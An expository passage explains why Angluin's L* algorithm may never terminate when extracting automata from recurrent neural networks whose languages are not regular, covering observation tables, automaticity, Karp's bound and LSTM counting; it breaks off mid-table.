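# Why L* may never finish on a recurrent network whose language is not regular

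## What is L*, and how can a recurrent network answer its questions?

L* is an algorithm that learns a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine, by asking questions about the strings that the machine should accept. Dana Angluin published it in 1987, and researchers have since worked to make it faster and extend it to other kinds of machine. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) lists smartcards and network protocols such as TCP and SSH among the systems that engineers have modelled this way. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied L* to trained recurrent neural networks, hoping to replace a large, opaque set of numbers with a diagram that a person can read. On some of these networks, L* does not finish. It proposes an automaton, receives a string that the automaton gets wrong, proposes a larger automaton, and continues like this until somebody stops it.

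### Words, automata and regular languages

An alphabet is a finite set of letters, a word is a finite sequence of letters, and a language is any set of words, finite or infinite. Words include the empty word, written λ. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word letter by letter. It starts in a fixed initial state, and its current state and the next letter determine its next state. It accepts the word if it ends in a state marked as accepting, and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

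We can reuse a small example from *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks as a Method for Black Box Explainability* (Mayr, 2019). The alphabet is a and b, and the language contains the words that repeat ab any number of times, such as λ, ab and abab. A DFA with three states accepts it. State 0 is the initial state and the only accepting one. The letter a leads from state 0 to state 1, and b leads from state 1 back to state 0. Every other transition leads to state 2, which has no way out. The DFA is in state 0 if the word so far is a whole number of ab's, in state 1 if it has one extra a at the end, and in state 2 if no continuation can put it in the language.

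We can define how much a machine has to remember without referring to machines. Any word can serve as a prefix, the beginning of longer words. A suffix w distinguishes two prefixes u and v if exactly one of uw and vw belongs to the language. If no suffix distinguishes them, u and v are equivalent. In the example, neither a nor b belongs to the language, but the suffix b distinguishes them because ab belongs and bb does not. The prefixes b and aa are equivalent because no suffix can extend either of them to a word in the language. This equivalence divides all words over the alphabet into three classes, one for each state of the DFA.

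The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, makes this general. A language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and the number of classes is then the number of states in its smallest DFA. Suppose a DFA with n states accepts the language. Two prefixes that lead to the same state still lead to the same state after any common suffix is added, so they are equivalent, and there are at most n classes. Conversely, if there are finitely many classes, one can build a DFA from them, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) does. The class of λ is the initial state, the classes whose words belong to the language are the accepting states, and the letter a leads from the class of u to the class of ua. Any other member v of the class of u would give the same transition,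 because if some suffix w distinguished ua from va, the suffix aw would distinguish u from v, and they would not be in the same class.

### The observation table

L* works with a teacher that answers two kinds of question about a language. A membership query asks whether a given word is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA, called the hypothesis, accepts exactly that language. If it does not, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a word that the hypothesis classifies incorrectly.

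L* uses these questions to try to find the classes of equivalent prefixes. It cannot try every suffix, so it keeps a finite list of them and treats two prefixes as equivalent until a suffix on the list distinguishes them. It records the answers in an observation table, which *Angluin's algorithm for learning a Finite Automaton* (Reid and Cao, 2023) describes as Angluin defined it. The table uses a set S of prefixes and a set E of suffixes, which both start with only λ. It has a row for every prefix in S and for every extension of such a prefix by one letter, and a column for every suffix in E. L* uses membership queries to fill the cell in row s and column e with 1 if the word se belongs to the language and 0 if it does not.

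Before it can propose anything, L* has to bring the table into order in two respects.

- The table is closed if the row of every one-letter extension also occurs as the row of some prefix in S. Where the row of sa has no match in S, L* adds sa to S. Without this repair a transition of the automaton would lead to a state that does not exist.
- The table is consistent if any two prefixes in S with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter follows both. Suppose s and t have equal rows, but sa and ta differ in column e. L* then adds the suffix ae to E, which is the exact form of the repair in the course handout *Learning Automata* (2024), and in that new column s and t differ. Without this repair one state would have two conflicting transitions for the letter a.

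L* reads its hypothesis from a closed and consistent table. The distinct rows of S are the states, and the row of λ is the initial state. A state is accepting if its row has a 1 in column λ. Reading the letter a takes the automaton from the row of s to the row of sa. If the teacher rejects the hypothesis, L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S, fills the new cells, makes the table closed and consistent again if necessary, and proposes a new hypothesis. A round is the work from one equivalence query to the next.

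Mayr runs the procedure on the language of repeated ab's. At first S contains only λ, whose row is 1, while the extensions a and b both have the row 0. The table is not closed, so a moves into S, and its own extensions aa (row 0) and ab (row 1) join the table. Now it is closed and consistent, and it has two distinct rows. The resulting two-state hypothesis cannot distinguish a from b, so it accepts bb, and the teacher returns bb as the counterexample. L* adds b and bb to S. The prefixes a and b still have equal rows, but ab has a 1 where bb has a 0, which is an inconsistency, and L* repairs it by adding the suffix b to E. With equal rows merged, the finished table looks like this:

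| Column λ | Column b | Prefixes in S with this row | Other extensions with this row | State of the DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | λ | ab | State 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a | none | State 1 |
| 0 | 0 | b, bb | aa, ba, bba, bbb | State 2 |

The table has three distinct rows, from which L* builds the three-state DFA described above. The teacher accepts it, and the run ends. Two suffixes were enough to separate all three classes. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) points out that if S and E contained every word, two prefixes would have equal rows exactly when they were Myhill–Nerode equivalent. The finite table approximates this equivalence, and it can err only by treating inequivalent prefixes as equivalent.

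### Why L* ends on a regular language

If the language is regular and has n classes of equivalent prefixes, no hypothesis can have more than n states. Each state is a distinct row, and when two prefixes have distinct rows, some suffix in E tells them apart, so they belong to different classes.

Every counterexample makes the next hypothesis larger. Reid and Cao derive this from a property of the current hypothesis, M. M agrees with every cell of the table, and any other DFA that does so has more states, except for copies of M with the states renamed. Let x be a counterexample to M. The extended table keeps all the old cells and adds the correct answer for x. The next hypothesis agrees with the extended table, so it also agrees with the old one. But it classifies x correctly and M does not, so it is not M or a renamed copy and must have at least one more state.

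The first hypothesis has at least one state, and each counterexample increases the number of states, which cannot exceed n. Reid and Cao conclude that L* makes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses. L* also cannot keep repairing the table forever within a round, because each repair produces a new distinct row and at most n − 1 such rows can be added in the whole run. The run must therefore end, and L* ends only when a hypothesis is accepted. The proof requires n to be finite, so it fails for a language that is not regular.

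The running time and table size depend on n and on the length m of the longest counterexample. By the end, E holds at most n suffixes and S at most n + m(n − 1) prefixes, and the longest word in a membership query has at most m + 2n − 1 letters. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, sums up the earlier result as a running time polynomial in n and m. L* does not control m, so a teacher that returns long counterexamples makes the table large even when the language is simple.

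Later versions of L* use the counterexample more efficiently. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes one that keeps only one prefix for each state, so it never has to check consistency. Given a counterexample, L* replaces a beginning of the word with the prefix for the state the hypothesis has reached at that point, then asks a membership query about the result. The answer is correct for the counterexample when nothing is replaced and wrong when the whole word is replaced, so it must change somewhere in between. A binary search finds such a place, and the letters around it supply one new prefix and one new suffix. L* still terminates because each counterexample adds at least one state, and there are at most n.

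### A trained network in the teacher's place

A recurrent neural network also reads a word letter by letter. It keeps a vector of real numbers, called its hidden state, and after each letter a fixed function computes the next hidden state from the current one and that letter. When the task is to accept or reject words, a classifier makes the decision from the last hidden state. Training sets the parameters of the update function and the classifier so that the network classifies a set of example words correctly. Two widely used designs, the LSTM and the GRU, both follow this scheme but use different update functions.

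Like a DFA, a trained recurrent network has a fixed starting state, moves to one definite next state on each input symbol, and classifies each state as accepting or rejecting. But its hidden states are points in a continuous space, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe it as a deterministic state machine that may be infinite. To their knowledge, they were the first to use such a network as the teacher in L*.

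L* uses this teacher to learn the network's language, the set of all words that the trained network accepts. This language may differ from the target language, the one that the network's designers trained it to recognise. If a network trained on repeated ab's also accepts abba, then abba belongs to the network's language, and a correct automaton for the network must accept it. Mayr gives three reasons for learning an automaton from the network rather than directly from the training examples. Finding a smallest DFA that fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. Networks such as the LSTM learn faster and generalise better, and they can also learn languages that are not regular. Finally, the training data may not be available, in which case one can only query the network.

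Membership queries are easy for a network. One runs it on the word and reads off the verdict.

Equivalence queries are the hard part. If the teacher is a finite automaton, a complete procedure exists for comparing it with the hypothesis, but with a more expressive model the check becomes nontrivial, as *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) observes. For programs in general the problem is undecidable, and Fica and Otop note that practical applications of automata learning have always approximated the answer. People who work with networks also approximate it, usually in one of two ways.

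The simpler way is to draw random words from a chosen distribution and run both the network and the hypothesis on them, a substitute that Angluin worked out in 1988. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and if there is none, the teacher answers yes. At the i-th equivalence query, Mayr draws (i ln 2 − ln δ)/ε words, rounded up. With probability at least 1 − δ, L* will then not accept a hypothesis that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of words from that distribution. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the teacher draws 74 words at the first query and 199 at the tenth.

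Weiss and colleagues instead divide the space of the network's hidden states into finitely many regions, treat each region as a single state, and compare the resulting finite automaton with the hypothesis. When the two conflict, they run the network on the words involved. The network's outputs either provide a counterexample for L* or show that the division is too coarse, in which case they split a region and restart the comparison.

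With either method, a "no" is reliable because it comes with a word on which the network and the hypothesis differ. A "yes" can be wrong, because the random words may have missed every disagreement, or the finite division of the hidden states may agree with the hypothesis while both are wrong about the network. Weiss and colleagues report one such case for an LSTM network trained on a language whose smallest DFA has five states. Their test accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

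## Why does L* keep producing larger automata when the language is not regular?

If the language is not regular and L* has a perfect teacher, one that answers every equivalence query correctly, L* proposes infinitely many hypotheses, each larger than the one before, and takes finitely many steps to reach each one. The usual proof that L* ends does not apply here, because it needs n, the number of classes of equivalent prefixes, to be finite, and n is infinite for a language that is not regular. The failure of that proof is not enough to establish the result, because L* might still stop for some other reason or keep repairing its table forever without proposing another hypothesis. A perfect teacher rules out both.

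### A perfect teacher can refute every hypothesis

Every hypothesis is a DFA, so the language it accepts is regular. If the teacher's language is not regular, the two languages differ, and a perfect teacher returns a counterexample, which is a word that belongs to one language but not the other.

The teacher never runs out of counterexamples, because every hypothesis, however large, misclassifies infinitely many words. If a hypothesis disagreed with the language on only finitely many words, we could build a larger DFA that keeps track of short words in full, treats those few words as exceptions, and otherwise behaves like the hypothesis. This DFA would accept exactly the teacher's language, which is impossible because that language is not regular.

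Reid and Cao's argument that each counterexample adds at least one state still applies, because it depends only on the table and not on n, the number of states in the minimal automaton. The k-th hypothesis therefore has at least k states. This growth must stop at n states if the language is regular, but it has no upper limit otherwise. Mayr therefore points out that no limit on the number of rounds holds for every trained network.

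The hypotheses do improve if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample. L* records each counterexample in the table, and all later hypotheses agree with the table, so no word can be a counterexample twice. For any length n, there are only finitely many words of at most n letters, so after finitely many rounds every counterexample is longer than n letters. Because the teacher returns a shortest counterexample, the hypothesis must then be right about all words of up to n letters. But since the language is not regular, every hypothesis is still wrong about some longer word.

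### Every round still ends

In the regular case, n also limited the number of repairs within a round. Without n, we need another reason why L* cannot keep repairing the same table forever.

Let g be the number of prefixes in S minus the number of distinct rows among them. This is the number of prefixes whose row repeats that of an earlier prefix in S, so g is never negative. The two repairs affect g differently.

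- To repair consistency, L* adds a suffix to E. Two prefixes in S that had equal rows now have different ones, and no rows that differed before become equal. The number of distinct rows rises by at least one while S stays the same, so g falls by at least one.
- To repair closedness, L* adds a prefix to S whose row did not occur there before. The number of prefixes and the number of distinct rows both rise by one, so g stays the same.

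A counterexample with m letters adds at most m new prefixes to S, so g is finite when the repairs begin. L* can then repair consistency at most g times in the round. Between two such repairs E is fixed, and each row is a string of |E| zeros and ones, where |E| is the number of suffixes in E. Only 2^|E| such strings exist, and each closedness repair adds a prefix to S whose row is new. L* can therefore make only finitely many closedness repairs before it must repair consistency again or propose a hypothesis, so the round ends for any language.

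A round can still be very long. One example is the regular language of words over a and b whose twentieth letter from the end is an a. The first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. Suppose the teacher returns an a followed by nineteen b's. L* adds the twenty nonempty prefixes of this word to S, which now has 21 prefixes but only two distinct rows, so g is 19. L* then makes 19 consistency repairs, the most that the argument allows, and E ends up with one suffix of each length from 0 to 19. With these suffixes, the row of a prefix shows exactly which of its last twenty letters were a's. All 2^20 combinations occur, and S must contain a prefix for each before the table is closed, so this one counterexample takes the hypothesis from 1 state to 1,048,576.

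So if L* produces no output for a long time, we cannot conclude that the language is not regular or that the round will never end.

### Balanced parentheses by hand

The language of balanced parentheses contains the words in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one and vice versa, such as λ, `()`, `(())` and `()()`. The depth of a prefix is its number of unmatched opening parentheses. Adding i closing parentheses balances a prefix of depth i but not a prefix of any other depth, so `(`, `((`, `(((` and so on all belong to different classes. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem the language is not regular.

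We can run L* on it with a teacher that always returns a shortest counterexample. At the start, S and E contain only λ. The row of λ is 1, and the rows of `(` and `)` are both 0. The table is not closed, so L* moves `(` into S and adds its extensions. L* can then build its first hypothesis from a table with one column.

| Column λ | Prefixes in S with this row | Other extensions with this row | State |
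|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | `()` | accepting |
| 0 | `(` | `)`, `((` | rejecting |

Hypothesis 1 has two states. It treats `(` and `)` alike as first letters, and since it accepts `()` it also accepts `))`. It is right about all words of length 0 and 1, so `))` is a shortest counterexample. (L* could have moved `)` into S instead of `(`. Its first hypothesis would then have accepted only λ and the counterexample would have been `()`, but the second hypothesis would have been the same.)

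L* adds `)` and `))` to S. The prefixes `(` and `)` have equal rows, but appending `)` to them gives `()`, which is balanced, and `))`, which is not. L* fixes this inconsistency by adding `)` as a new suffix.

| Column λ | Column `)` | Prefixes in S with this row | Other extensions with this row | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | λ | `()` | depth 0 |
| 0 | 1 | `(` | none | depth 1 |
| 0 | 0 | `)`, `))` | `((`, `)(`, `))(`, `)))` | sink |

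The sink is the rejecting state with no way out. This table is the same as the final table in Mayr's run on repeated ab's, except for the names of the letters. L* has made the same queries and received the same answers, because every word queried so far is either in both languages or in neither. For repeated ab's, the teacher accepts the three-state DFA and the run ends. Here the hypothesis wrongly sends `((` to the sink, and the teacher returns `(())`, the only four-letter word that the hypothesis misclassifies.

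L* adds the new prefixes `((`, `(()` and `(())` to S. The prefix `((` has the same row as `)`, since neither is balanced on its own or after adding one `)`. But adding `)` to each gives `(()`, which has a 1 in column `)`, and `))`, which has a 0 there. L* repairs this inconsistency by adding the suffix `))`.

| Column λ | Column `)` | Column `))` | Prefixes in S with this row | Other extensions with this row | State |
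|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | λ, `(())` | `()` | depth 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | `(`, `(()` | `(())(` | depth 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | `((` | `(()(` | depth 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | `)`, `))` | `(((`, `)(`, `))(`, `)))`, `(()))` | sink |

Hypothesis 3 has four states and accepts the balanced words whose depth never exceeds 2. The teacher returns `((()))`.

From here on, every round follows the same pattern. Hypothesis k has k + 1 states, one for each depth from 0 to k − 1 and one for the sink. It wrongly sends the prefix of k opening parentheses to the sink, so the shortest counterexample is k opening parentheses followed by k closing ones, a word of 2k letters. L* adds the prefixes of this counterexample, finds that k opening parentheses have the same row as `)`, and separates them by adding a suffix of k closing parentheses. This gives a state for depth k. However, the table now contains k + 1 opening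 parentheses only as an extension with a row of zeros, so L* wrongly maps that prefix to the sink in the next hypothesis.

The table grows faster than the automaton. When L* proposes hypothesis k, S contains k(k + 1)/2 + 1 prefixes, so at the tenth hypothesis it has 56 prefixes for 11 states. The extra prefixes also increase the number of membership queries.

If the teacher returned longer counterexamples, the automata would grow faster, but L* would still keep producing larger ones. For example, if the teacher answered hypothesis 2 with ten opening parentheses followed by ten closing ones, L* would make nine consistency repairs in one round and go from 3 states to 12. The resulting hypothesis would still fail at depth 11.

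Weiss and colleagues saw the same opening counterexamples, `))`, `(())` and `((()))`, when trained networks took the teacher's place.

### How many states a given length requires

A measure called automaticity lets us check whether a better algorithm than L* could find a small automaton that is right about long words, because it depends only on the language and not on the algorithm. *Automaticity .1. Properties of a Measure of Descriptional Complexity* (Shallit and Breitbart, 1996) defines it as the smallest number of states in any DFA that is right about all words of at most n letters. The DFA may do anything on longer words. We write A(n) for this number.

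Automaticity never decreases as n grows. For a regular language it eventually stays constant, since one DFA is right at every length. Glaister and Shallit, in *Automaticity III*, recall that the converse also holds, so a language is regular if A(n) stays below some fixed number. If q states were enough at every length, one of the finitely many DFAs with at most q states would have to be right for infinitely many values of n, and therefore right about every word. For a language that is not regular, A(n) must therefore grow without limit, and so must the automata produced by any method that gets longer and longer words right.

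Glaister and Shallit also give a way to calculate A(n), which they credit to Kaneps and Freivalds. Two words are n-dissimilar if some suffix distinguishes them and neither word is longer than n letters with the suffix added. A(n) is the size of the largest set of words in which every two are n-dissimilar. This resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with a limit on length.

For balanced parentheses, the words made of 0 to ⌊n/2⌋ opening parentheses, together with the word `)`, form a set of ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 words, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. If n is at least 1, every two of these words are n-dissimilar. Adding i closing parentheses to the word of i opening ones gives a balanced word of 2i letters, and the same suffix balances no other word in the set. So at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 states are necessary. That many are enough, because no balanced word of n letters goes deeper than ⌊n/2⌋, and a DFA can use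 one state for each depth from 0 to ⌊n/2⌋ and one for the sink. Hence A(n) = ⌊n/2⌋ + 2.

In the run above, hypothesis k has k + 1 states and classifies all strings of length up to 2k − 1 correctly. By the formula, no DFA with fewer states can do this. L* therefore adds no unnecessary states in this run, and the growth comes entirely from the language.

More generally, automaticity gives both a lower and an upper bound on the size of a hypothesis. A hypothesis that is right about all words up to length n has at least A(n) states. If the longest word in the table has N letters, the hypothesis has at most A(N) states, because L* proposes the smallest DFA that agrees with the table, and the smallest DFA that is right up to length N also agrees with it.

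### Karp's lower bound

Richard Karp proved in 1967 that if a language is not regular, A(n) cannot grow as slowly as, for instance, the logarithm of n. *Automaticity and Rationality* (Shallit, 2000) gives the theorem in the form that if a language is not regular, then A(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n. Replacing the 2 with any smaller number, or the 3 with any larger one, makes the theorem false.

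The proof uses the fact that if two DFAs with p and q states accept different languages, they differ on some word of at most p + q − 2 letters. We can show this by grouping the p + q states so that two states share a group when they accept exactly the same continuations of at most i letters. At i = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time i increases by one, at least one group splits, until the grouping stops changing for good. There can be at most p + q groups, so this happens by i = p + q − 2, and longer continuations don't separate any more states.

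Now suppose that Karp's theorem were false for some language that is not regular. Then from some length onwards A(n) would always be less than (n + 3)/2, and as A(n) is a whole number, it would be at most (n + 2)/2. Since A(n) grows without limit, there is a length r beyond that point with A(r + 1) greater than A(r). Take a smallest DFA that is right up to length r and a smallest one that is right up to length r + 1. They agree on all words of at most r letters. They differ on some word of r + 1 letters, because otherwise the smaller DFA would do for length r + 1 as well. By the fact about pairs,

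r + 1 ≤ A(r) + A(r + 1) − 2 ≤ (r + 2)/2 + (r + 3)/2 − 2 = r + 1/2,

which is impossible.

Balanced parentheses meet the bound at every length n from 1 upwards, because ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 equals (n + 3)/2 when n is odd and is larger by one half when n is even. At all of these lengths, the language is about as easy for finite automata as a non-regular language can be, but L* still needs a new state for every two letters added to the length up to which its automaton is correct.

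The words "infinitely many" in the theorem matter because A(n) can stay constant for a long time. One example is the language over the single letter a whose words have lengths 10, 100, 1,000 and so on through the powers of ten. *Automaticity II* (Pomerance, Robson and Shallit, 1995) gives a formula for A(n) over one-letter alphabets. It uses a row of digits for the words of 0, 1, 2, ..., n letters, with 1 for a word in the language and 0 for a word outside it. If t is the length of the longest block at the end of this row that also occurs earlier in it, possibly overlapping, then A(n) = n + 1 − t. At n = 9,999, the row ends in 8,999 zeros, so t is 8,998 and A(n) is 1,002. At n = 10,000, the row ends in a 1 after those zeros. The longest earlier match is the 1 at position 1,000 with the 899 zeros before it, so t drops to 900 and A(n) jumps to 9,101.

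Suppose L* has proposed the DFA with 1,002 states that accepts exactly the words of 10, 100 and 1,000 letters. This DFA is right about every word of fewer than 10,000 letters, so testing it only on those words would reveal no error. The shortest counterexample has 10,000 letters, and every shorter word is a prefix of it. The next hypothesis must be right about the counterexample and all these prefixes, so it grows from 1,002 states to at least 9,101 in a single round.

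If a language is regular and its smallest DFA has n states, any incorrect hypothesis with q states has a counterexample of at most n + q − 2 letters. There is no such guarantee for a language that is not regular. If its gaps are wider than those between powers of ten, the next counterexample can be arbitrarily long compared with the hypothesis.

### Languages that need exponentially many states

Many languages far exceed Karp's minimum. One example is the language of palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Take two different words u and v over two letters, both of length ⌊n/2⌋, and add u backwards to each. The first becomes a palindrome and the second does not, and neither has more than n letters. All words of length ⌊n/2⌋ are therefore n-dissimilar to one another, so A(n) is at least 2^⌊n/2⌋. Shallit's results give a higher minimum, 2^(⌊n/2⌋ + 1) − 1. A DFA that recognises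 palindromes has to store the whole first half of the word, whereas one for parentheses has to store only one number.

| Language | Automaticity A(n), n ≥ 2 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ab's (regular) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced parentheses | ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 | 12 | 22 |
| Equally many a's and b's | n + 1 | 21 | 41 |
| Palindromes over two letters | at least 2^(⌊n/2⌋ + 1) − 1 | at least 2,047 | at least 2,097,151 |

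The formula for equally many a's and b's also comes from Shallit. It grows about twice as fast as the one for parentheses because the automaton has to count how far ahead either letter is.

Automaticity can also grow at intermediate rates. For each whole number k, Glaister and Shallit construct a language whose automaticity grows in proportion to n^k. Each word consists of k blocks of zeros, each ending in a 1, followed by an exact copy of that whole sequence. To check the copy, the automaton has to store the lengths of all k blocks, and the number of possible combinations multiplies with each block.

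Palindromes are still far from the worst case. Shallit and Breitbart show that, over two letters, A(n) can reach at most roughly 2^(n + 2)/n for large n, and that almost all languages come within about a factor of two of that bound. Most languages in this sense have no pattern a machine could find, so the result describes a teacher whose answers are effectively random.

Even a simple rule can require many states, and the number can depend on the direction of reading. One of Glaister and Shallit's examples contains the words over 0 and 1 in which some 1 has exactly 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two letters after it. It is a non-regular relative of the language with an a in twentieth place from the end. Since the word could end at any point, the automaton must keep track of many recent positions at once, and for infinitely many n it needs at least 2^(n/3) states. If the words are written backwards,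 the automaton only has to count letters from the start and check for a 1 at one of the right places, so the number of states grows in proportion to n. L* builds automata that read from left to right, so their size would grow exponentially for the first language and linearly for its mirror image.

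## Is the language of a trained recurrent network regular?

With a perfect teacher, L* finishes on a trained network if the network's language is regular and runs forever if it is not. Whether the language is regular depends on the arithmetic one assumes. On an actual computer, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so the language is always regular. But its smallest DFA can be too large for L* to build in practice, and then theories that allow infinitely many values are a better guide to what L* will do.

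### Unlimited precision

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. Because a network has a fixed number of units, it has to store the contents of the machine's unlimited tape in the digits of its hidden state.

The construction splits the tape at the reading head into two stacks, which are lists that the machine can change only at the top. One unit stores a whole stack as a number q between 0 and 1. In base 4, q has the digit 1 for each stored 0 and the digit 3 for each stored 1. The units apply a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 as they are and turns smaller numbers into 0 and larger ones into 1. Every stack operation then has a simple formula.

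- Putting the bit I on top changes q to q/4 + I/2 + 1/4.
- Removing the top bit I changes q to 4q − 2I − 1.
- The top bit of a nonempty stack is σ(4q − 2).
- The value σ(4q) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.

For example, a stack with a 1 above a 0 is written as 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. Its top bit is σ(13/4 − 2) = 1, and removing that bit leaves 1/4, or 0.1 in base 4, which represents a single stored 0. Siegelmann and Sontag calculate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. Therefore, no general procedure can decide from the weights whether a given unit will ever take the value 0, since such a procedure would solve the halting problem.

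Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that trained networks do not meet the conditions of this theorem. The simulating network reads its whole input and then computes for as long as it needs, whereas the networks that L* queries take one step per letter and accept or reject the word after the last one. The simulation also needs two more binary digits for each bit it stores, so storing roughly 15 zeros exhausts a 32-bit number. Finally, training is unlikely to find the carefully arranged weights that the simulation requires.

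A recurrent network that takes one step per letter can still recognize a language that is not regular if its numbers have unlimited precision. For balanced parentheses, it can store the depth of a prefix as a number that starts at 1, halves at every opening parenthesis and doubles at every closing one. This number stays between 0 and 1, so the method works only if the network can tell very small numbers apart.

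### A hidden state of finitely many bits

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages. With finite precision, the hidden state has finitely many possible values, so the network is a DFA with those values as its states. Conversely, the proof turns any DFA into a simple recurrent network with one hidden unit for each pair of a state and a letter.

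The first half also applies to LSTMs and GRUs, because it uses only the finite number of values and the fact that the same word always produces the same result. A hidden state of d numbers with 32 bits each has at most 2^(32d) values. For d = 100 this is 2^3200, or about 2 × 10^963. An LSTM with 100 units also has a second vector of 100 numbers, its cell state, which raises the limit to 2^6400, or about 4 × 10^1926.

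L* makes at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses on a language with n classes of equivalent prefixes, so these figures do limit how many rounds it can run. But a computer running a billion rounds per second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10^26 rounds. If n is anywhere near the limit, L* would still end in theory, but not in any practical amount of time.

A particular network's smallest DFA may be much smaller than the limit, because many hidden states may be equivalent or impossible to reach. The language of a network trained on repeated ab's, for example, may well have a three-state DFA. Suppose instead that a network recognises balanced parentheses by storing the depth as a 32-bit floating-point number and adding or subtracting 1. This format can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216) but not the next one, and adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. The network therefore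 cannot distinguish greater depths from 2^24. Its language is regular, and the smallest DFA has one state for each depth from 0 to 2^24 and one for the sink, or 16,777,218 in all.

With shortest counterexamples, L* gains only one state per round here, so it would need about 16.8 million rounds to reach this DFA. By then the rows for S alone would have about 2.4 × 10^21 cells. At a billion cells per second, filling them would take some 75,000 years, even if a word of millions of letters took no longer to classify than a short one. A version of L* that keeps one prefix per state would have far fewer cells to fill, but with shortest counterexamples it would still need millions of rounds. Until the very end, the run would be identical to a run on the true language of balanced parentheses.

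### Why LSTMs can count

Some trained networks do contain such a counter. Weiss and colleagues show that the LSTM's design makes one easy to build, while the GRU's rules it out. They also assume finite precision, but by this they mean a limit only on how finely a number can vary, not on how large it can become. Their claim that a network can be more powerful than a finite automaton therefore doesn't contradict the argument above.

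An LSTM computes each entry c of its cell state from the previous one by the rule

new c = f × (old c) + i × u,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change u lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the network adds or subtracts 1, depending on the letter. With f at 1 and i at 0 it keeps the count, and with both at 0 it resets the count. Nothing limits the size of c.

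A GRU instead computes

new h = z × (old h) + (1 − z) × u.

This is a weighted average, so h always stays between −1 and 1. A simple recurrent network has the same limit if it passes its state through the function tanh. To count higher, either network has to place the counts closer together within this range, and finite precision limits how close they can be. A GRU would also have to hold its gates at exact intermediate values, whereas an LSTM can count with its gates pushed to their extremes. William Merrill and others later studied this extreme case, calling the networks saturated. There too, LSTMs can count, while GRUs and simple networks are finite automata.

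Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple network cannot keep a count as a binary number spread over several units if one letter has to raise the count and another has to lower it. Here a positive unit stands for 1 and a negative unit for 0. Before tanh is applied, the two letters' effects on a unit differ by a fixed amount, whatever the current state. From a count of 1, going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the "up" letter must have the larger effect on the middle unit. From 3, going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so the "up" letter must have the smaller effect, which is impossible if the difference is fixed.

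A counter is still much weaker than a Turing machine's tape. A machine with q control states and k counters, each of which changes by at most 1 per letter or resets to 0, can reach at most q(2n + 1)^k configurations in n letters. Since there are 2^n words of n letters over a and b, two of them must lead to the same configuration when n is large, so the machine cannot check whether the second half of a palindrome mirrors the first. The automaticity A(n) of the machine's language is likewise at most q(2n + 1)^k. L* may therefore run forever on a counting network, but the number of states grows only polynomially with the length of the words in its table, not exponentially as for palindromes.

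Weiss and colleagues also checked whether networks learn such counters through training. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on the words a^n b^n, which consist of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256 and visibly used one entry of its cell state as a counter. The GRU accepted words with one b too many from n = 39, well inside its training range, and rejected all correct words beyond n = 198. On a test set of 1,000 words, many of them near misses, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. When they added a third block of n c's and trained up to n = 50, the LSTM was right until n = 100, while the GRU wrongly accepted a word with nine a's, ten b's and twelve c's.

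The LSTM eventually fails because its gates never quite reach their extremes. If the counter rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by only 0.98 for each b, it stands at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each, and one more b brings it close to 0. This matches the network's behavior after n = 256, when it began to reject a^n b^n and accept words with an extra b. In exact arithmetic, the network's language would not be regular even with this drift, because prefixes with more a's would still need more b's, giving infinitely many classes. *Neural Sequence Models* (Weiss, 2022) shows automata that L* extracted from a network trained on the same language, which were correct up to n = 20 when time ran out.

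### Non-regular networks from regular examples

A network can learn a non-regular language even if its target language is regular and very simple. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) describes networks with only two hidden units and 17 adjustable numbers, trained on seven small sets of example words. Masaru Tomita had compiled these sets in 1982 and found a DFA with at most five states for each.

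With two units, the hidden state is a point in a square. Blair and Pollack take the region of the square that the network visits and divide it into accepting and rejecting points. They then split any part in which the same letter takes some points to one part and other points to another, and repeat this. If the splitting stops, the parts are the states of a DFA that matches the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never stops.

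A computer can carry this out only on a grid of points, where the splitting always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore ran it on grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. If a network's language is regular, both grids should give the same automaton once they are fine enough. Otherwise, the finer grid should give a much larger one. The table shows the results for each network when it had learned its examples.

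| Training set | States in Tomita's DFA | States on the coarser grid | States on the finer grid | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | already regular |
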